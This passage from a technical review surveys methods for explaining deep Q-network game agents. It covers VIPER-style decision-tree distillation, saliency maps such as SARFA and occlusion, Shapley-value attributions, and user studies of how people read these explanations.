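The close tree is wrong by less than 1%, but it waits. Since waiting changes nothing, it keeps waiting and never collects the reward, while the poor tree plays perfectly.

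If the close tree and the DQN disagreed only in this state, out of 100 equally common states, they would agree 99% of the time. But the tree would still earn nothing in any game that reached this state.

Liu and colleagues also found that a tree with a good fit didn't necessarily play as well as the DQN. They attribute this to a conflict between matching the network across many states and matching it in the states that matter most for the score.

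### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

VIPER, a method by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addresses this conflict by using Q-values to decide which states matter. Its tree outputs only actions. If $V$ and $Q$ are the true values of the network's policy, the cost of the tree's action in a state is

$$\ell(s) = V(s) - Q(s, \pi_{\text{tree}}(s)).$$

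Bastani and colleagues prove that adding up this loss over the states the tree visits gives exactly the reward it loses compared with the network. Their proof assumes a fixed number of steps and no discounting, but the same result holds for the waiting example. Each wait loses 0.05, so the total loss is $0.05 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = 5$, which is the whole reward.

VIPER builds its tree in rounds:

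1. The network plays some games, and the program records the states and the network's actions.
2. The program draws training examples from these records. The chance of drawing a state is proportional to $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, the cost of the worst possible mistake there.
3. A standard algorithm fits a tree that predicts the network's action.
4. The tree plays the next games. The network supplies the action it would have taken in each state, and the program adds these examples to the records before returning to step 2.

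After several rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree. Letting the tree play matters because its mistakes can lead to states the network would never visit. An earlier method, DAgger, also let the learner play, but it treated every mistake as equally serious.

The Q-values in the earlier update example, 5.1, 5.4, 4.9 and 5.0, give a weight of 0.5. If the lowest were 0.4 instead of 4.9, the weight would be 5, and VIPER would draw the state ten times as often.

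The waiting state has a weight of only 0.05, even though waiting forever loses everything. VIPER could still correct a tree that keeps waiting, because each wait adds another copy of that state to the records, labelled "collect".

Bastani and colleagues also construct a task in which the policy that agrees more often with the network earns less. One policy differs from the network in only a few steps, however long the game is, but earns nothing. The other differs in a fixed share of its steps and earns almost the maximum, for example 299.5 out of 300.

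VIPER's trees played perfectly in Atari Pong, Cart Pole, and a simplified version of Pong. Each had fewer than 1,000 nodes, and they were about a tenth the size of DAgger's trees. For Atari Pong, the tree received features such as positions as input, rather than pixels.

The main purpose of these trees was formal proof. For the simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues combined the tree's rules and the ball's motion into one set of equations, searched for a starting position from which the agent would lose, and found one. After lengthening the paddle slightly, they proved that the tree never loses. The proof does not cover the network that the tree imitates.

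*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that they play badly when no tree can approximate the network well. VIPER's weights also depend on the Q-values, so a critical state gets too little weight if the DQN wrongly gives two actions almost equal values.

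VIPER also needs the network to label new states. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) avoids this by training a simple policy from a fixed log. It uses the advantage of the action the simple policy would take, instead of the value lost by taking the worst action, and adds a penalty for departing from the original agent's action probabilities. The motivating example is trading, where the choice to buy usually matters little but matters a great deal when prices jump. A drawback is that, in the waiting example, a fixed log would contain the state only once per game, because the original agent never waits.

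### SILVER and ReShap on DQN agents

Two recent methods imitate the actions of DQN agents without using their Q-values. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extends SILVER, a method for tasks with two actions, to Atari games with 9 or 18. The extended method reduces each screen to 16 numbers with a convolutional network, then computes Shapley values, which estimate how much each number contributes to the agent's choice.

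They then use K-means on the Shapley values to sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, they pick a state about equally far from both centres and check which action the agent takes there. This "RL-guided labelling" replaces the original method's assumption that each cluster corresponds to one action. Finally, they fit a simple model to the labelled states.

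Nine actions give 36 pairs and 18 give 153, so in Ms Pacman, which has nine actions, the simple model learns from only 36 examples. Even so, Qian and Zhao report that the substitutes scored only slightly below the DQN. In RoadRunner, the tree scored slightly higher than the DQN, although it chose the same action in only 54.7% of states.

ReShap, introduced by Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, drops the search for boundary states and trains on every state the agent visits. It still computes Shapley values, but only to describe the agent's choices. The results for DQN, as a share of the original agent's return, were:

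| Task | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman | About 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| RoadRunner | 98.9% | 90.5% | About 0% |
| LunarLander | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Linear regression fails because it predicts the action's number and rounds it. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. When left and right are about equally likely, the model may therefore predict 2 and fire the main engine. Logistic regression avoids this by computing a separate score for each action. Like a PPO actor's preferences, these scores aren't in units of reward, though they may look like Q-values.

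Qian and colleagues describe their LunarLander DQN as one of their weaker agents. Even small differences look large as percentages of a low return, so scoring 198.4% of the DQN's return doesn't necessarily mean landing well.

The Atari trees are also less readable than they seem. They branch on conditions such as whether feature 13 is above 0.81, and nobody knows what feature 13 means. Qian and colleagues print trees with only three levels, but the reported scores come from the full trees. In LunarLander, the features are physical quantities such as speed and angle, so people can at least understand each condition.

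### Linear controllers in Voronoi regions

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) divides the states into regions instead of using a tree. Each state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest. Within a region, the action is a linear function of the state.

The experiments use TD3 rather than a DQN. TD3 is an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, such as how hard to push a car. The method starts with one region and fits its formula to recorded actions. It then uses TD3's critic, which estimates Q-values, to rate the formula's actions. It adds new regions where the ratings are lowest, provided they are far enough from the existing centre.

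Deproost and colleagues compared this with adding regions at random, over 20 runs per task:

| Task | TD3 return | Return, critic-driven | Regions | Return, random | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

The critic made the substitutes much smaller but not consistently better. Part of the reason may be that a low Q-value is a poor sign of bad imitation. Suppose the formula picks the best action in one state, worth 2, and an action worth 5 in another state, where the best is worth 10. The method would add a region in the first state before the second because its Q-value is lower, even though the formula already picks the best action there. Ranking states by how much the formula's action differs from the original agent's would avoid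 this.

### Error in values, agreement in actions, and reward

These methods use Q-values in different ways, and only two of them produce readable models of the values themselves.

| Method | What the readable model outputs | How it uses Q-values |
|---|---|---|
| i-DQN | Q-values | Computes them from the keys and acts on them |
| LMUT | Q-values | Fits them |
| VIPER | Actions | Weights the training states |
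| SILVER with RL-guided labelling | Actions | Doesn't use them |
| ReShap | Actions | Doesn't use them |
| Voronoi regions | Actions | Decides where to add regions |

A substitute that outputs only actions can show when a DQN takes each action, but not why it values a state at 5.4 or rates one action 0.3 higher than another.

The word "fidelity" hides this difference because Liu and colleagues use it for the error in predicted Q-values, while Qian and colleagues use it for the share of states where the substitute and the agent choose the same action. Both also measure the reward the substitute earns, which tests how well it plays. In the waiting example, the close tree does well on the first measure and badly on the other two.

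Agreement also depends on which agent played the games that the states come from. A substitute may match the DQN almost perfectly in states the DQN visits, but when the substitute plays, one mistake can lead it into states where neither has had much training.

An LMUT that copied a DQN perfectly would also copy its overestimates, but it can record the rewards and transitions in each leaf too. A researcher could treat these records as a small model, compute the value of each leaf from it, as Zahavy and colleagues did with clusters, and compare the results with the Q-values in the same leaves.

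### Success for different reasons

A substitute can also match an agent's actions while choosing them in a different way. Suppose a DQN plays Pong by following the ball, while a decision tree follows the opponent's paddle. If the opponent always tracks the ball, the two can agree in every recorded state. The tree would then be a wrong explanation of how the DQN plays, but this would only show if the opponent stopped tracking the ball.

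This problem appears in the results for ReShap and SILVER. In LunarLander, the tree agreed with the DQN in 78.0% of states but earned less than half its return, while logistic regression agreed in only 73.0% and earned almost twice the DQN's return. Logistic regression can't have earned that return by copying the DQN faithfully. The RoadRunner tree also beat its DQN, with only 54.7% agreement.

Bastani and colleagues can reply that their tree is meant to replace the network. If the tree controls the system, its rules are what matter, and a proof about the tree also holds for the system. That is a good answer for anyone willing to use the tree. Qian and colleagues could say the same, since they treat return as their main measure and agreement as secondary. But they also present the substitute as a way to understand the original agent, and a high return does little to help with that.

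Annasamy and Sycara largely avoid the objection because the i-DQN is the agent, and its keys produce the Q-values it acts on. The images of the keys are a separate interpretation, however, and may be wrong. Liu and colleagues can argue that matching the Q-value of every action is harder than matching only the best action, so a substitute is less likely to succeed for different reasons. It still could, because two features that always change together can predict the same Q-values equally well.

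Researchers can separate such features by changing one without the other and checking whether the network and its substitute respond alike. In the Pong example, they could move the opponent's paddle while leaving the ball where it was. If the tree's action changed and the DQN's didn't, the tree would be the wrong explanation, however well it played.

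## Testing explanations of DQN agents on pixels and with people

A *saliency map* colours every pixel on the screen by how strongly it affects the network's output. It extends the idea of changing one object at a time.

Zahavy and colleagues used gradients to compute saliency maps, measuring how fast a DQN's value estimate changes as each pixel gets brighter. If the value rises by 0.03 per unit of brightness, the pixel's score is 0.03. A single backward pass gives the scores for all pixels, but they describe only the effects of tiny changes, so they may not show what happens to the value when an enemy disappears and many pixels change by a large amount.

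Perturbation methods make larger changes. They alter a patch of the screen, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) blurs each patch, which makes its contents uncertain. Testing only every fifth pixel in each direction reduces the number of runs on a DQN's 84 × 84 screen from 7,056 to 289.

The agents in that paper were A3C agents, whose policy and value outputs each get their own map. A DQN's Q-values combine the two.

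### Changing the value or changing the choice

With the earlier Q-values of 5.1, 5.4, 4.9 and 5.0, the agent picks the second action. The table shows how three patches of the screen might change these values.

| Effect of removing the patch | New choice | Change in the chosen action's Q-value | Half the summed squared changes | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers every Q-value by 2 | Second action, as before | 2.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
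| Lowers only the second Q-value, by 0.5 | First action | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| Raises only the first Q-value, by 2 | First action | 0 | 2.0 | 0.31 |

The first patch might show extra bricks, which make every action more valuable. It raises all four Q-values by 2, so it doesn't affect the choice, yet it scores by far the highest on both of the simpler measures. A map of these scores would show what makes the state valuable, but a reader could easily think it shows why the agent chose its action.

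In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to answer the second question. SARFA first turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and measures the fall, $\Delta p$, in the chosen action's probability when a feature is removed. Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the first patch scores 0.

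SARFA also penalises features that mainly affect other actions. It leaves out the chosen action, computes a softmax over the rest, and measures how much these probabilities change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is 0 if they stay the same. The final score combines the two parts:

$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

Puri and colleagues illustrate SARFA with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish traps the black queen and rook with a bishop. The white queen plays no part in this tactic, and SARFA doesn't highlight it. The older methods do, because removing the white queen makes all of White's moves worse.

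The penalty is more questionable. Without the third patch, the agent would take the first action, so the patch is part of the reason it prefers the second. An explanation of why the agent chose one action over another should arguably include the patch. The penalty has little effect in this example, lowering the score only from 0.34 to 0.31, because when $\Delta p$ is small, the score is close to $2\Delta p$ unless $K$ is also small.

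Because of the softmax, SARFA scores depend on the units of reward, as SPOT's probabilities do. If the Q-values were ten times larger, the second patch's score would rise from 0.18 to 0.92.

None of the agents that Puri and colleagues explained was a DQN. Stockfish searches ahead using a heuristic evaluation of each position, and their Atari agents used A3C, which has no Q-values. Puri and colleagues show only example frames for Atari.

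### Does a DQN use the score on the screen?

Zahavy and colleagues used gradient maps to investigate a weakness of DQNs in Breakout. Clearing the wall of bricks earns 448 points, and then a second, identical wall appears. The best agents of the time scored around 450, which suggests they cleared the first wall and earned almost no points on the second. The displayed score distinguishes the two screens, so a network that relied on it might treat the second wall as unfamiliar.

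Zahavy and colleagues' maps for several games showed that the value estimate was sensitive to the score pixels. That supports the first half of the explanation, but a gradient of the value doesn't show that these pixels change the agent's moves. They suggest training an agent that can't see the score, but don't report doing so. A quicker test would be to change the displayed score on the first wall and see whether the agent starts to play badly.

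Huber, Limmer and André (2021) later compared saliency methods on DQN agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They found that the methods other than SARFA regularly highlighted the score, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. We would expect this if the score raises or lowers all Q-values together, as the first patch in the table does. The result is only a hint, because they looked at only some of the maps and their agents weren't the ones Zahavy and colleagues trained.

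### Turning a map into a prediction

Saliency maps are easy to over-interpret. In Seaquest, Zahavy and colleagues saw that the map highlighted a diver the agent shot at, and concluded that the agent had mistaken the diver for an enemy. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) use this as an example of an unfalsifiable claim, because it is unclear what observation would count against it.

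They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experiments. In two of these, the researchers changed the input to see how the agent responded. Annasamy and Sycara, for example, added a pellet in Ms Pacman.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating three things in every claim: what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour results. A researcher can then change the game and check whether the saliency map and the behaviour change as the claim predicts. They did this with ToyBox, which has versions of some Atari games that let researchers set the position of every object.

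In Breakout, one map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the map should still highlight the gap after the whole wall moves sideways. But the highlighting became weaker when the wall moved left and stronger when it moved right. Mirroring the bricks also changed the pattern. This counts against a general skill of aiming at tunnels, but the agent may still have learned to aim at a tunnel in its usual place. The shifted walls were also unlike anything the agent had seen in training.

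In the maze game Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died earlier, yet the score's saliency stayed almost the same. The agent's play depended on the score, but the saliency map didn't show when changing the score would hurt the agent's performance.

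In Amidar, moving enemies closer to the player or further away had almost no effect on their saliency, although nearby enemies had seemed more salient than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between saliency and distance were weak and differed in direction between the five enemies.

These tests show that people can draw wrong conclusions from saliency maps. They used A2C agents, not DQNs, so they aren't evidence that a DQN ignores tunnels or depends on the score. A researcher could run the same tests on a DQN and record both its Q-values and its actions.

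### A benchmark on DQN agents

Huber and colleagues used DQNs trained on Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders to compare five perturbation methods, including SARFA, the blurring method and *occlusion*. Occlusion slides a black square across the screen and measures the change in the chosen action's Q-value.

Huber and colleagues first tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. If a map stays the same, it can't be explaining the trained network. Most methods passed, but maps from the blurring method changed little when they randomised the output layer. That method adds up the changes in all the outputs. When they measured only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, the maps became far more sensitive to the trained weights.

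The second test started with a completely covered screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, beginning with those that the map ranked highest. If the map is right, the network's output should recover quickly. Huber and colleagues measured the area under the recovery curve for the chosen action's Q-value, as a share of its original value, and separately for its advantage. The advantage here is presumably relative to an average over actions, since the best action has no advantage over itself. These are the average results for 1,000 states per game, with black as the covering:

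| Game | Q-value: occlusion | Q-value: SARFA | Q-value: random map | Advantage: occlusion | Advantage: SARFA | Advantage: random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

In all four games, occlusion was better at finding pixels that affect the Q-value and SARFA at finding those that affect the advantage, as the example with three patches suggests. In Breakout, though, versions of LIME, which covers whole segments of the image at a time, did better than both.

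The results depended heavily on what covered the pixels. With random noise instead of black, all the methods did poorly on the advantage, and in Frostbite and Space Invaders a random map beat them all. Switching occlusion to grey squares and SARFA to blurring mostly fixed this, but both then did little better than a random map when the pixels were covered in black. A map therefore shows which pixels matter for one kind of damage to the screen.

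Some scores also look strange. An area of 5.65 appears to mean that partly covered Frostbite screens had, on average, over five times the Q-value of the complete screen. Mostly black screens are unlike the screens the DQN was trained on, so its outputs for them may be nearly arbitrary. Atrey and colleagues edited the game itself, which at least produces complete game screens.

Huber and colleagues' appendix also misstates the formula for SARFA, setting $K$ equal to the divergence $D_{KL}$ instead of $1/(1+D_{KL})$. If they ran the method that way, it would reward features for affecting other actions instead of penalising them, and the results would be for a different method from the original.

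### Shapley values for three different questions

Perturbation maps usually remove one patch at a time, so they can miss features that matter only in combination. Shapley values, which come from game theory, consider every combination. They divide a result among the players who produced it. If $v(C)$ is the result that a group $C$ achieves and $F$ is the set of all players, the share of player $i$ is

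$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

A player's Shapley value is the average difference the player makes on joining, over all the orders in which the players could join. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two parties have a majority, so each party's share is one third, despite their different sizes.

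To explain an agent, the features of the state become the players. Beechey and colleagues point out that researchers then have to decide what to divide up, and that earlier work often left this unclear. They distinguish three possibilities:

- *Behaviour* is the probability that the agent takes a certain action. For hidden features, the method averages over the states the agent visits that match the visible ones.
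- *Outcome* is the return the agent actually gets if some features are hidden from it in this one state and it plays normally afterwards.
- *Prediction* is the estimated return, again averaged over the hidden features.

An invented example shows how different the answers can be. An agent must choose between two doors. One sign shows which door hides a prize, and another shows whether the prize is worth 2 or 10. All four combinations of door and value are equally common, and the agent has learned to pick the correct door. In the current state, the prize is behind the left door and is worth 10.

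| What is divided up | Neither sign visible | Door sign only | Prize sign only | Both signs | Share of door sign | Share of prize sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of going left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outcome: expected return | 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Prediction: estimated return | 6 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 |

The door sign gets all the credit for the agent's behaviour and reward, but the prize sign gets all of it for the prediction. An explanation of a DQN's value estimate could therefore leave out the only feature that determines the agent's choice.

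A prediction attribution also doesn't show whether the prediction is right. The features' shares always add up to the difference between the full estimate and the average one, so if the network overestimates a state's value, the shares include that error.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead divides up the difference between two actions' Q-values. In the example, going left is worth 10 more than going right. Averaging over hidden features as before assigns 8 of that 10 to the door sign and 2 to the prize sign. The prize sign gets a share because the size of the prize affects the difference. The paper limits the method to fully trained policies, since poor Q-values would make the differences unreliable.

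Features that always change together cause a further problem. In the earlier Pong example, a DQN follows the ball while the opponent's paddle tracks the ball perfectly. Either one is enough to predict the DQN's move, so the ball and the paddle each get half the credit for its behaviour, even though the network ignores the paddle.

### Making Shapley values computable

The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature. Eight features have 256 combinations, 36 have about 69 billion, and a DQN's input has 28,224 pixel values. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) present FastSVERL, which replaces the exact Shapley calculation with trained networks.

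The first network receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the agent's action probabilities or value estimate. States that look the same after masking get the same prediction, so minimising the squared error makes the network learn the average of the agent's outputs over those states, which is the $v(C)$ in the formula. A second network learns to output the shares of all the features at once. It trains on a weighted least-squares problem whose solution is the Shapley values, and a final correction makes the shares add up to the right total.

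Outcomes are harder to explain, because hiding features can change the agent's move and therefore its later rewards. Beechey and Şimşek train a value network that takes the state to explain and the set of visible features as extra inputs. Its training targets follow a given policy, as in fitted Q evaluation.

They tested the method on a DQN agent playing a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, with 8 features and 53 states. They could compute the exact answers, and the method's mean squared errors were below 0.01. For action probabilities, this limit corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points, which is small for a feature that changes the probability by 50 points but large for one that changes it by 5.

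In the largest version, with 36 features and at least 280 billion states, training still settled after about two million updates in total. Nobody could compute the exact answers at that size, so the result shows that training is stable but doesn't establish that the explanations are accurate. In one example, the method reassuringly gave no credit to the empty rows of the board.

When the training states came from the replay buffer, reweighting them to correct for older policies reduced the error, but states from fresh play by the finished agent still gave better results. Beechey and Şimşek also found that replacing the first network's averages with single sampled states halved the training time and matched the accuracy achieved with exact averages. They didn't test the method on Atari screens or with users.

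### What people conclude from explanations

A correct explanation is of little use if people misread it. Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles, some with saliency maps of Stockfish's move. The players solved 57% without a map, 72% with maps from SARFA, 41% with maps from the blurring method, and 25% with maps of the change in the chosen move's Q-value. These results show that the Q-value maps were much worse than no map and also slowed the players down, although Puri and colleagues write that they were marginally better.

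This shows that a misleading map can do harm. But the players had to find a good move, not explain how Stockfish found it, so a map could help just by highlighting the right pieces.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested how well people understood an agent. They divided 124 participants into four groups and showed them the agent playing a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent predicted, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both gave significantly better descriptions of how the agent worked than the group that saw neither. Unlike a standard DQN, the agent predicted each type of reward separately.

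Septon and colleagues used Double DQN agents and combined reward bars with policy summaries, which are short selections of important moments from the agent's play. The bars helped people identify an agent's priorities more than the summaries did, even though the bars were unreliable forecasts of reward. The summaries gave some additional help when two agents had similar priorities.

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), by Towers, Du and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on standard DQNs. They trained DQN agents to play Ms Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four explanations of each type and had to pick the agent's goal from the four options. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

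| Explanation | Correct answers | Confident or very confident answers, out of 400 | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent playing from a similar situation | 53.0% | 271 | 57% |
| Predicted rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 180 | 37% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 220 | 28% |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 188 | 24% |

People did no better than chance with SARFA, yet they were confident in almost half of their answers. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. These results show that people readily infer a goal from a map that may not contain enough information to identify it. The maps could still be correct, because SARFA explains only the next move, and agents with different goals may often make the same move for the same reason.

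The predicted rewards come from Temporal Reward Decomposition, so they are parts of the agent's Q-value. People recognised the goal of losing a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative rewards. For the other three goals, they were right only about 30% of the time on average, though the predicted rewards should often have been enough to tell these goals apart. For example, an agent that earns 0.5 for every step it survives should predict a steady stream of equal rewards, while one that eats ghosts should predict rare rewards. Participants also rated this explanation the hardest to understand, and some said the explanations or the task were confusing.

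So people could tell whether the predicted rewards were positive or negative, but mostly failed to use their size and timing. Better instructions might help, since the whole survey took a median of only 14 minutes and covered four unfamiliar kinds of explanation. The videos, which show no Q-values, worked best.

None of these studies asked people to predict how much reward an agent would collect. A researcher could show participants the Q-values or their parts, ask them to predict the agent's return from a saved state, and compare their predictions with the actual returns. Including some networks with known errors would show whether people notice when the Q-values are wrong.
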